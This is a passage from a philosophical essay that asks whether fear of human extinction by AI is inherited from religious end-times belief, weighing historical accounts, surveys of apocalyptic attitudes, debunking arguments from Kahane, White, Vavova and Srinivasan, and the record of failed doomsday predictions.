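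Moynihan also describes Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who made forecasts about technology. Teilhard believed that technological civilisation was forming a kind of planetary brain, and that this higher intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He compared its arrival to a tumour that buds off from humanity, pushes it aside and takes its place. This is much closer to human extinction by AI than anything in Revelation is. But Teilhard welcomed the prospect, and Moynihan compares him with today's accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Moynihan calls the two visions similar but does not trace a line of influence from one to the other.

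According to Moynihan, the quarrel between accelerationists and people who worry about safety is much older still. In Greek, the word for "perfect" is related to words for "end" and "die", and Christian thinkers disagreed for centuries about whether to hurry towards a perfection that would end human life as we know it. Gregory of Nyssa warned in the fourth century against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit wanted to reach it at once and abandoned moral rules to do so. But people also divide into the eager and the wary over ordinary proposals, such as a new airport, so the resemblance cannot show that either side in the AI dispute inherited its position.

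The conclusion that everyone could die looks like the part of the argument least likely to come from Abrahamic end-times belief. In his 2020 history of the idea of human extinction, Moynihan argued that this idea is modern and quite different from the religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes a moral order in which the good are rewarded, the wicked are punished, and history turns out to have had a point. Extinction ends that order because it removes the only beings known to make moral judgements. He wrote that "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". He still holds to the distinction but now thinks that traces of the older idea can influence the newer one.

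The psychologists Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) give a similar history in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They note that many religious traditions describe catastrophes that are terrible but temporary, and they date the secular idea of extinction to the Enlightenment, when people began to study the earth's past, population growth and probability. Those sciences let people arrive at the idea without scripture. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review a field that still relies on such evidence, from asteroid craters to the fossil record.

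Christian doctrine may even rule extinction out. A Catholic priest who was writing a doctoral thesis in theology at Durham University posted an essay, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that Sankar attacked. He wanted Christians to take threats to humanity's survival more seriously. A commenter who had grown up Catholic and left the faith answered that they could not do this and remain Christian. The central reasoning was roughly this:

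1. Christ will return to judge the living as well as the dead.
2. He can judge living people only if some people are alive when he returns.
3. Therefore humanity will not die out before Christ returns.

The first premise comes from the Nicene and Apostles' Creeds. The commenter also cited Saint Paul, who describes people still alive on that day, and Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church.

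The priest thinks this turns Christ's return into a safety net. Several early Christian writers believed that prayer and penitence could delay or hasten the end, so its date may depend partly on what people do. God lets individuals fail to live as God hopes, and the priest sees no reason a species could not fail too. The commenter replied that scripture says some individuals will be lost, but never says this of humanity as a whole and seems to promise the opposite.

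The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to whether the fear of extinction comes from end-times belief, because both sides assume that traditional Christianity did not teach human extinction. Believers therefore could not have handed the idea down in finished form. The priest grants that his view requires a development of doctrine. He notes that Thomas Aquinas treated a universe without humans as an impossible supposition, and he argues that while the Church was forming its dogma, nobody could conceive of humanity destroying itself. If anything, a Christian who expects Christ to return has a reason to reject the conclusion of the extinction argument.

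A critic can still reply that people can inherit only part of a story. Someone who stops believing in God might still expect the catastrophe but no longer expect the rescue, and the result would look a lot like extinction. Moynihan gives an example of how lost beliefs can leave feelings behind. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a firm atheist, yet he wrote about the eventual death of the universe with great emotion, as if somebody had cheated him of eternal life. This kind of inheritance is possible but hard to test, because the critic can count both the similarities and the differences between the religious story and the AI story as evidence that one came from the other.

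A better test is to look at when ordinary people first feared that technology would destroy civilisation, as Ben Landau-Taylor does in the Palladium essay, published in April 2026. The closest match he finds before the modern era is Christian millenarian movements, but their members expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia. He finds no popular fear of technological doom in the early Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s, or after the 1860s, when railways, mass production and electric light were changing daily life. Intellectuals worried that Britain would run out of coal and lose its industry, but the public took almost no notice.

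After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West suddenly began to warn that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. In 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. That same year, T. A. Rickard gave a similar warning in *Man and Metals* and filled it with references to the Gadarene swine, Daniel before Belshazzar and the fall of Nineveh. Rickard took these images from the Bible, but he was afraid because of the recent war and the growing power of weapons.

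If Christian belief were enough to produce fear of technological doom, the fear should have been common by the 1860s, when churches were full and machines were everywhere. It came half a century later, directly after an industrial war, which suggests that people were responding to what they had seen machines do. But Landau-Taylor relies on his reading of public debate and does not count anything, so a historian who found a wave of frightened Victorian pamphlets could overturn his argument. He also dates when the fear became popular, which can be much later than when the idea first appeared. He notes that philosophers speculated about artificial minds replacing humanity before the electronic computer existed, and that stories of robot uprisings go back to the play *R.U.R.* of 1920. Finally, the war may have set off a fear that Christian expectation had made people more prone to. Testing this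 would require studying countries that went through industrial war without a Christian past, and the essay covers only the West.

The historian Richard Kyle gives religion a larger role. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* reports his view that early secular ideas about the end of the world grew out of religious ones, and that the two interacted significantly until the start of the twentieth century. He also thinks that both kinds arise from disasters, social upheaval and disappointed hopes. Those shared causes could produce similar stories in people who had borrowed nothing from each other, which makes the history harder to interpret.

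The historical evidence suggests that religion very probably shaped the hope that AI will perfect the world, and it supplied much of the imagery in which people express their fears. But the idea that humanity could simply cease to exist more likely came from science, and it conflicts with the religious doctrine it is supposed to come from.

### Present influence

If religious stories make people today more afraid of AI, then within one country, people who expect a religious end of the world should fear AI more than their nonreligious neighbours. Among people who work on AI, the worried ones should also come from religious homes more often than the others. And the fear should be more common in countries with a long Jewish, Christian or Muslim history than elsewhere.

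A critic may answer that everyone in a Christian country absorbs the end-times stories, even people who never go to church. If so, comparing people within one country would show little, and the main test would be comparing countries.

The most detailed study of individuals is *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, the researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes the questionnaire, which measured how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural power will, how much personal control they feel they have over it, and whether they regard it as good or bad. The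 researchers then randomly assigned each participant to judge one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI.

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), nearly a third of the participants believed the world would end within their lifetime. Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to think that a divine power would bring about the end, and they viewed it more favourably. Nonreligious people scored very low on both questions and thought the end less near, but they scored about the same as everyone else on whether humans could cause a global catastrophe.

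The extinction argument describes an end that humans cause, that would be bad, and that people might still prevent. Study participants who thought humans would cause the end saw global threats as more severe, and religious and nonreligious people hardly differed in that belief. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action against the threats, such as martial law or spending a tenth of national income. The most distinctively religious belief in the study was therefore associated with less support for prevention, whereas one would expect more support if that belief were driving demands to stop AI.

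Other results fit the inheritance thesis better. People who thought the end of the world was near saw threats as more severe and supported more extreme action, and religious participants tended to expect the end sooner. Someone whose church taught her that the world will end soon may well find warnings about AI easier to believe. People who regarded the end of the world as a good thing also supported more extreme action to address the threats, and the researchers could not explain why.

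Together, end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the threats were, according to StudyFinds. That is a sizeable share for a survey of attitudes, but it does not mean that 15% of the fear comes from religion, because the figure includes the belief that humans will cause the end, which a person can hold without any religion. The figure may also be partly circular, since someone who expects humans to destroy the world will naturally rate the ways they might do it as severe.

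Petrova notes that the patterns remained when the researchers accounted for personality, politics, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But a survey taken at one time cannot establish causation. Worry about AI might lead a person to think the end is near, rather than the reverse. The 1,409 participants were also divided among five kinds of risk, so only about 280 would have judged technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about AI in particular and no direct evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

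Critics have also described fear of climate change as a secular version of the apocalypse, so research on climate attitudes offers a parallel. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* finds mixed evidence on how end-times belief relates to those attitudes. In one study of mostly young evangelical students, participants saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as outright destruction. People who see it this way are unlikely to spread a fear of extinction.

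Personality may also affect how people view AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an online study in which most people disagreed with extremely negative views of AI. People who were lonelier, more prone to anxiety or less familiar with technology held less favourable views of its large-scale effects. If any of these traits is more common in one religious group than another, a simple comparison of the groups could make the trait's effect look like an effect of religion.

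In a small survey, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 people in the United States and 143 in China how likely humans were to go extinct this century. Most Americans are Christian, and many American churches teach about the last days, while only a small minority of people in China are Christian or Muslim. If inherited religious stories were the main cause of such fears, the American estimates should have been clearly higher.

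The study did not find the predicted higher estimates in the United States. The median (middle) estimate was 5% there and 15% in China. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), so the study does not show that Chinese people are more worried. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected lower estimates in China for reasons unconnected with religion, such as greater optimism about the future.

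Two samples of this size are weak evidence. The researchers recruited them through different online panels, and people who answer online surveys may differ from the general population. The question covered extinction from any cause, so respondents could have been thinking of nuclear war or the climate. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. When participants in an earlier study were asked when humanity would go extinct, only 3.1% gave a date within the next hundred years, yet about three-quarters of the people in these two samples thought there was at least a 1% chance of extinction in that period. Chinese culture also has its own end-times ideas, including Buddhist teachings about a final age of decline, so a high estimate in China would not prove that religion plays no part.

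Attitudes to extinction also bear on Moynihan's distinction. Only 6.5% of the American sample thought it would be good if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, and 68.6% thought it would be bad. Some of Billet's religious participants, by contrast, viewed the end of the world favourably. The samples and questions differ, but the contrast makes sense if people take "the end of the world" to mean that something better will follow and "human extinction" to mean that no one will be left.

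An older Ipsos poll, from May 2012, covered more countries. It found that one in seven people around the world believed the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) doubts that many of them meant it, since few seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The same doubt applies to surveys about AI. Some people who tell a pollster that AI will kill everyone may be enjoying a frightening thought, and their number may vary by country.

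A proper test would ask representative samples in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, China and several Western countries the same question about human extinction by AI. Neither Coleman's survey nor the Ipsos poll did this, so neither provides the data needed to judge the prediction about countries. Even good polls would need careful interpretation. South Korea has millions of Christians and India about 200 million Muslims, so neither can represent a country without Abrahamic religion. Countries also differ in how much people trust their governments, how far they expect technology to make them richer, and how much English-language discussion of AI reaches them. Western respondents could be more worried simply because they have heard the extinction argument more often. Comparing Christians with non-Christians within South Korea would remove many of these differences.

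Much of the original accusation was about the people closest to the technology, so a survey of their religious upbringing would be useful evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The worry therefore extends well beyond one movement, but these figures are not broken down by religious upbringing.

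A survey of researchers' religious upbringing would need to include both those who worry about AI extinction and those who don't. If 60 out of 100 worried researchers had a religious upbringing, that wouldn't support the critics if 60 out of 100 unworried researchers had one too. Only a difference between the two groups would count in favour of religious influence, and it would have to persist among researchers of the same age and nationality. Thelot and Geraci compare texts, which can't show whether such a difference exists.

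## Testing whether such an origin would undermine the belief

Even if religious culture helps to cause the fear of AI extinction, and the evidence for this is thin, the fear may still be reasonable. A critic who thinks this origin undermines the fear needs a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief loses its justification because its cause has no connection with its truth. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that his train is late, his belief is unjustified even if it is true, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the train was late. The critic claims that religious culture would likewise produce the fear of AI extinction whether or not the danger was real.

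### Kahane's two premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that such arguments share. He calls a process "off track" if, like the coin, it does not track the truth. Applied to AI, his schema gives a more exact version of the dinner guest's case against the believers:

1. (Causal premise) Religious culture explains why a person believes that AI could kill everyone.
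2. (Epistemic premise) Religious culture is an off-track process for beliefs about AI.
3. Therefore the person is not justified in believing that AI could kill everyone.

The epistemic premise, so called because it concerns knowledge and justification, is fairly easy to accept. Whoever wrote Revelation knew nothing about computers, so the book's contents cannot depend on how computers behave. Old stories may contain sound lessons about power, as a defender might say, but such lessons are too general to settle whether an AI system could kill everyone.

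The causal premise is much harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some off-track causes, meaning causes that don't track the truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and nobody doubts relativity for that reason. A critic has to show that off-track causes explain the belief so fully that nothing truth-tracking contributed to it. Showing that religion had some influence on a believer is not enough.

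Kahane also discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may then have looked for and found good reasons for it, and these may have kept him convinced. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. In post hoc rationalisation, by contrast, the bias that produced the belief also shapes the reasons the person later offers for it. A critic of AI fears can therefore grant that an argument keeps a believer convinced today and still ask whether the believer's culture made that argument look better than it is.

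In reply to those who would ignore a belief's origin and examine the reasons for it directly, Kahane distinguishes whether a belief could be justified from whether a particular person's belief is justified. Even if there is an excellent case for the danger from AI, it doesn't justify the belief of someone who has never read it and is afraid because of a film.

### Blocking and undermining

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that Tom has a baby boy. If asked why he believes this, he would say he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it. Other causes can count against a belief's justification, and White distinguishes causes that block justification from discoveries that undermine it.

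Two variations on his example show the difference. Suppose he had never heard the name and believed the baby was a boy only because he hoped so. His belief would be unjustified from the start, whether or not he noticed the hope's influence. Now suppose he remembers the name but then learns that the colleague who told him gives people false names half the time as a joke. His belief was reasonable until he learned this, and the discovery undermines it even if the colleague told him the truth.

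A critic who says that the religious origin of the fear of AI blocks its justification means that believers never had good grounds for it. The origin then hardly matters, because people without good grounds are unjustified wherever their fear came from, and the critic still has to show that they lack such grounds. The origin matters more if the critic means that learning about it should change the mind of someone whose fear was reasonable until then.

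White doubts that learning about an origin adds much either. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses White's doubts using the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. He also noticed that Harvard philosophers tended to reject this distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied.

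According to White, Cohen should be troubled that equally capable people disagree with him, and the story about Oxford only draws attention to that disagreement. If White is right, someone who accepts the extinction argument should worry that many well-informed people reject it, which she can learn without studying the history of religion.

Vavova answers that disagreement and a suspicious origin are both evidence that one may have made an error, and that either can exist without the other. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but a person who discovered the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt what she believed. This seems right, and it matters for AI because researchers who all agree may share a bias that discussion within the group would not reveal.

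### When to revise

Most off-track causes are harmless. Vavova imagines an experiment to identify the harmful ones. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer concludes that they do and buys a puppy for her grandmother. The researchers later email her to say that, for half of the volunteers, the video contained hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that everyone in that half adopted it. They cannot tell her which half she was in.

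The volunteer cannot argue that because pets do help and she believes they do, the video must not have influenced her. That argument relies on her reading of the data, which is what is in doubt. One of the researchers can reasonably ignore the possibility that someone manipulated her too, because she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer has about a 50% chance of having seen the hidden cues.

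The volunteer's chance of having seen the cues could be even higher. Suppose the data convinced all 50 volunteers who saw the cues but only 25 of the 50 who did not. Of the 75 convinced volunteers, 50 had seen the cues, so her being convinced would be evidence that she had seen them too, with a probability of two-thirds.

Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means the reason cannot rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being unreliable or overconfident.

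Vavova rejects the stricter, seemingly safer rule that people must revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are not mistaken, because hardly any belief would survive it. You might be a brain in a vat, with a machine feeding you false experiences, and you have no way to rule this out without relying on those experiences. The rule would therefore require you to give up everything you believe about the world. But if a friend with the right equipment confessed that he had tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you would have evidence of error, not just the thought that error is possible.

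White also saw that the stricter rule leads to general scepticism, and concluded that people must sometimes trust their own reasoning without independent evidence that it is reliable. Vavova thinks her milder rule makes this unnecessary. If she is right, a critic has to produce evidence that religion probably misled believers in AI extinction, not just challenge them to prove that it didn't.

### Three people who fear AI

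Ruth grew up in a church that taught that the end of the world was near. She has since left the church and has watched a lot of films about killer robots. She feels sure that AI could kill everyone, but has never read an argument for this. Dennis knows no computer science, but he has read that many AI researchers think extinction is possible, and he takes their word for it. Ines is a machine-learning engineer who went to the same church as Ruth. She spent a year comparing the five premises with the technical literature and came to accept each of them.

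Ruth's belief fails every test. Only sermons and films explain it, so Kahane's causal premise is true of her. In White's terms, that origin blocks her justification, since she never had any grounds. She also has the independent reason that Vavova requires, because she knows that people who get their views about a technology from sermons and films are often wrong about the details. She should therefore lower her confidence to the level her other information supports.

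Dennis is harder to judge because his case depends on other people. Taking the word of those who know more is a normal way to acquire true beliefs, so relying on researchers doesn't by itself make his belief unjustified. But it matters why the researchers are afraid. If most of the worried ones are like Ines, their word connects Dennis to the evidence. If most are like Ruth, his belief has the same kind of source as hers, passed on by people with better credentials, and finding this out would undermine it.

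Under Vavova's principle, Dennis need not revise his view until he has good reason to think that the worried researchers are like Ruth. A survey of their upbringing would help him judge this, and evidence about how they learned from one another might too. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen's case in which the leading Harvard philosopher was extremely charismatic and his Oxford counterpart was dull. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that the Harvard students had been swayed by their teacher's charisma, as cult members are, and worry less about his own view. If worried AI researchers had mostly learned from a few charismatic figures and their unworried colleagues had not, Dennis would have a reason to trust the worried ones less, even if religion played no part.

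Dennis also chose which experts to believe. Researchers are divided about the danger, as the survey mentioned earlier shows. If he listens only to the worried ones because their warnings remind him of stories he heard as a child, his choice has the same fault as Ruth's belief, even if the researchers reasoned perfectly.

Ines passes the tests if she remains convinced because of her year of reading. Her church may explain why the subject interested her, but that wouldn't count against her belief, just as Einstein's theories would be no less credible if he had gone into physics because he lacked musical talent. She would fail if she had spent the year collecting reasons for something she was determined to believe. It would be a good sign if her reading had changed her mind, for example if she had started out certain that everyone would die within ten years and finished with a much lower estimate.

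### Culture and what seems plausible

A critic can object that checking the premises wasn't enough, because Ines still had to judge how plausible they were, and her culture may have shaped that judgment too. Nobody has watched a superintelligent system try to take control against human resistance, so Ines has to judge premise 4 partly on evidence and partly on a feeling about how such a contest would go. Somebody who grew up with stories about an all-powerful being may find an all-powerful machine easier to believe in. Careful checking may not remove this influence, since the volunteer in Vavova's experiment had also looked carefully at the data.

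The objection is good, but it affects some premises more than others. Kahane observes that in ethics a belief's origin matters most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Premises 1 and 3 rely less on intuition, since people can compare premise 1 with existing machines and reason through premise 3 for themselves. Premises 4 and 5 depend more on imagining something that has never happened, and premise 5, that everyone would die, is also the most likely to have come from a religious story.

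Still, Ines has not received an email like the volunteer's. A critic could gather the evidence for one by giving the same file of evidence about premise 5 to engineers from religious and nonreligious homes and asking how likely they think the premise is. If those from religious homes answered 60% on average and the others 30%, Ines would have good reason to think that upbringing affects how people read this evidence, and that it may have affected her.

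Ines would not know which group was wrong, because engineers from nonreligious homes might underrate catastrophes just as badly. Cohen likewise had no reason to think Oxford trained philosophers better or worse than Harvard, so he could conclude only that the error might be his. With nothing else to go on, Ines might move from 60% to the midpoint, 45%. If she gave each of the other four premises 80%, her estimate for the whole argument would fall from about 25% to about 18%, a real but modest change for such a strong bias.

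Without such a result, Ines is in what Yarandi calls a gray case in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023). His example is Silvia, a historian of medicine whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds documents showing that the Soviets stopped an outbreak of plague in the 1930s by quarantining the infected. A friend who has not read the documents tells Silvia not to trust her judgment of them, because of her upbringing. The remark is worrying but doesn't seem strong enough to make Silvia give up her conclusion. Yarandi thinks people in such cases have a reason to recheck their belief, which is different from a reason to abandon it.

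Another of his examples shows how useful a check can be. A historian called Jane learns that someone has planted forged documents in one of her city's more than 800 libraries. It is very unlikely to be the library she used, so she doesn't need to retract her findings. She phones her library anyway and learns that forgeries had replaced over 90% of its historical documents before she began her research. Ines could similarly check premise 5 by asking colleagues with a different background to argue against it as hard as they can.

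Yarandi holds that such checks are commendable but that good reasoning never requires them, so we could not criticise Ines as a thinker for leaving them out. That seems too lenient if she advises a government on AI, but she would then owe the check to the people her advice affects.

### Whether debunking proves too much

If any cultural influence on what seems plausible made a belief unjustified, nobody could have a justified belief about the future, including the belief that AI is harmless. Kahane describes the same problem in ethics, where some philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral intuitions they reject. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street point out that evolution influenced moral beliefs in general, favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. A philosopher who uses the argument against an opponent may therefore discredit her own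 moral beliefs too. Kahane thinks she could avoid this if evolution explained only some moral beliefs and she could roughly tell how strongly it had influenced each. She should then reduce her confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. This rule is sensible for AI too, because culture probably affects Ruth's belief far more than Ines's.

Srinivasan is more doubtful about the whole project. She uses the term "alethic indifference" for the complaint that the process behind a belief gives us no independent reason to expect true beliefs about the matter. She doubts that anyone can show from this complaint that the believer lacks knowledge, though it feels damaging.

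Srinivasan thinks the best attempt to show that a belief's origin undermines it relies on the idea of safety. A belief is safe if the method that produced it could not easily have led to a false one, and only safe beliefs can be knowledge. But it is hard to say which method a person used. A critic may tell Srinivasan that she is a feminist because she believes whatever her political education taught her, and that a different education would have taught her the opposite. She replies that her method was to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. Which description people favour will depend on whether they think feminism is true, so the critic has assumed what he was supposed to prove.

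The same dispute could arise over whether Ines followed the technical literature or her upbringing. But it should be easier to settle, because the experiment with the two groups of engineers would show how much upbringing matters when the literature is the same.

Srinivasan's other objection is that the critic's argument defeats itself. Philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If an accidental origin undermines a belief, it also undermines belief in the safety principle, which is one of the critic's premises. *The Archimedean Urge*, an earlier paper of hers, explains that philosophers long ignored arguments from accidental origins because we believe everything we do because of accidental facts about ourselves, including the fact that we exist at all. Self-defeat leaves the critic with little reason to offer his opponents for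 accepting his conclusion, though, as she says, it does not make the conclusion false.

A critic of AI fears can avoid self-defeat by arguing, with evidence, that this origin tends to mislead people about this subject, instead of claiming that all accidental origins undermine beliefs. That is all Vavova's principle requires. Someone who accepts her principle because of where he studied may keep accepting it until he has evidence that studying there misleads people.

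People who keep their beliefs despite such arguments have to think their history was lucky. Sometimes this is reasonable. Srinivasan knows that living things only appear to have a designer because she lived after Charles Darwin. The theologian William Paley, who died four years before Darwin's birth, was not so lucky. But Darwin's evidence would probably have convinced Paley, whereas a Christian has little reason to think that more evidence would convert a Hindu. Disputes about AI are closer to Paley's case, because people from any background can examine what the machines do. Premise 5 is an exception, since nobody would survive to see it fully confirmed.

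Vavova and Srinivasan disagree about when people may call themselves lucky. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could simply count a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore the discovery that a hypnotist had given them the belief. She holds that once people have independent evidence of error, they cannot use the disputed belief as evidence that they were lucky. Srinivasan thinks people can sometimes be justified in believing they were lucky even if they cannot show it without circular reasoning, but she adds that this is no comfort to anyone who has already lost confidence. The disagreement makes no difference to Ines, who has no independent evidence of error. It does not help Ruth either, because Srinivasan's confidence in feminism comes from reflection on experience, and Ruth has nothing comparable.

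Srinivasan also sees a use for these histories that has nothing to do with justification. On her reading, Nietzsche cared little whether conventional morality was true. He studied its history to find out what it did, and concluded that it held exceptional people back. Beth Singler asked the same about the fear of AI. Talk of extinction may make AI companies look important, or it may get politicians to listen. Either effect would help explain why the fear spreads, but would not make extinction more or less likely.

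### The same argument against optimists

Defenders can make the same debunking argument against optimists. If fear of extinction comes from Revelation, they say, confidence in survival comes from belief in providence, God's guidance of history towards a good end, or from the faith in progress that replaced it. This is at least as plausible as the critics' story, given Löwith's account of progress and the Christian doctrine that seems to rule out extinction. But Blumenberg's objections to Löwith apply here too, and defenders would need the same kind of evidence about present-day optimists that critics need about pessimists.

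Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and thinks that anyone who uses one should first rule out a similar influence on their own belief. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Nietzsche would have replied that Singer's own concern for everyone's welfare was a leftover from Christianity.

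This reply does not restore Ruth's justification. If two witnesses contradict each other and both turn out to have been asleep, neither becomes more believable. The optimist should become less sure that humanity will survive, and Ruth less sure that it is in danger, but this doesn't mean that they should adopt a view halfway between their own.

Suppose Ruth puts the chance of extinction by AI at 40%, and Walter, who grew up with a firm faith in progress, puts it at 0.1%. If the evidence that neither upbringing has distorted supports 5%, both should move to 5%. They have no particular reason to choose the midpoint of their original estimates, about 20%, because it averages two distorted figures. They also shouldn't settle on 50% simply because they have lost their old reasons.

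Many people have probably absorbed both influences. Suppose the undistorted evidence available to one such person also supports 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If religious fear multiplied her odds by four and faith in progress divided them by four, the two would cancel and her estimate would be right by accident. If faith in progress divided her odds by eight instead, they would be 1 to 38, or about 2.6%, and removing both influences would raise her estimate. A critic who points out the religious origins of people's views about AI therefore cannot assume that doing so will make them less afraid.

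The symmetry reply works only against people who are confident that humanity will survive. It does not answer some critics, who make no forecast and say only that Ruth has no grounds for hers. It is also weak against optimists who have arguments, such as David Watts, who argues that machines depend on electricity, because they are in the same position as Ines. And many people expect humanity to survive because it has already survived a long series of predicted ends. That reason comes from the historical record, so they still have it even if optimism can be traced back to providence.

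## Using the record of failed doomsday predictions

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not happened. Someone who dismisses the fear of AI for this reason is relying on the record of similar warnings, not on where the fear came from. It is sensible to ask of any warning how often similar ones have been right.

1. Every prediction of the end of the world whose date has passed was wrong.
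2. The warning that AI could kill everyone is a prediction of the same kind.
3. Therefore the warning is probably wrong too.

Suppose a mechanic has told forty customers that their brakes were failing, and each time a second mechanic found nothing wrong. The forty-first customer has good reason to doubt him, wherever he learned his trade. She is judging him by his record, so she does not commit the genetic fallacy. Her brakes could still be failing, so the argument is not deductively valid, but it only has to make its conclusion probable.

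The AI warning's cultural origin can still matter to premise 2, because a critic may say that the warning belongs with religious prophecies because it resembles them. The critic then has to show that the features they share tend to make such warnings wrong. If all forty of the mechanic's customers drove red cars, that would be no reason to ignore a different mechanic who warned the driver of a red car.

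### How critics present the record

Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published just after Jacob Coxon's resignation, opens by quoting Coxon's warning about AI, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg's 2018 warning about fossil fuels, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. It adds President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. After so many such predictions, the editors see no reason to worry about the latest one.

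Ehrlich's prediction failed badly. It implied at least a billion deaths, and the famines of the 1970s killed a tiny fraction of that. The other examples are weaker. Carter said the oil could run out if consumption kept rising by 5% a year, but consumption did not keep rising that fast. According to Thunberg's sentence, climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. That is a much stronger claim than most climate scientists make, but it sets a deadline for action and no date for extinction, so humanity's survival past 2023 does not refute it.

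The editorial first gives Coxon's warning as "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", though it quotes him more fully later. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) gives the original wording, in which Coxon reports what the people building AI believe could happen. If humanity survives to 2030, that won't show that he misreported them, or even that they were wrong to think extinction was possible.

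Instead of treating all warnings of catastrophe alike, a more careful critic might compare evangelical Christians who expect the end soon, climate scientists, and AI researchers, and ask whether each group's methods tend to find the truth and whether its earlier predictions came true. Climate scientists do well on both questions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections from older climate models and reported in 2019 that ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Evangelical predictions of the end have all failed. AI researchers also have a history of broken promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that many people in the field were disappointed with what it had achieved in 25 years. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost about $850 million, ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for. The critic therefore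 trusts the climate scientists and groups the AI researchers with the evangelicals.

An advantage of this version is that it does not dismiss climate change along with the Book of Revelation. But the failed predictions about AI were mostly hopeful ones, and they failed because progress was slower than researchers expected. These failures count against premise 1 of the extinction argument, especially against early dates for it, but hardly at all against the other four premises. More recently, forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2016, a computer program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, when many experts had thought this was about ten years away.

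The comparison also sets climate scientists' early predictions against the final prediction about AI, that it will cause extinction. Climate scientists' good record comes from predicting average temperatures, and nobody has tested a prediction that climate change will end civilisation. Some early predictions about AI have also come true.

Every field starts without a record of successful predictions. When the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, no climate forecast had ever succeeded. He had only physics to support him, and anyone who judged him by his field's record would have ignored a correct prediction.

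### From a count to a probability

A critic can turn the record into a probability in four steps. She chooses a reference class, the group of past cases to compare with the new one. She counts how often the predicted event occurred in those cases, which gives the base rate. She uses the base rate to estimate a probability, then adjusts the estimate for anything that makes the new case different.

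Suppose the critic chooses religious and occult prophecies that gave a date for the end of the world, and collects 200 with no successes. Wikipedia has a long list of end-times predictions, and *no fun damentalism*, a personal newsletter, remarks that none of them has come true. Giving the next prophecy exactly zero chance of coming true would still be rash, just as three tails in a row would not show that a coin can never land heads.

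The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

After no successes in 200 cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a 1/202 chance of success, or about 0.5%. The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each failure makes high rates less likely relative to low ones, and the rule gives the average of the rates, weighted by their updated probabilities. If p is the unknown rate, the average after 200 failures is the integral of p(1 − p)^200 from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of (1 − p)^200 over the same range, which equals 1/202.

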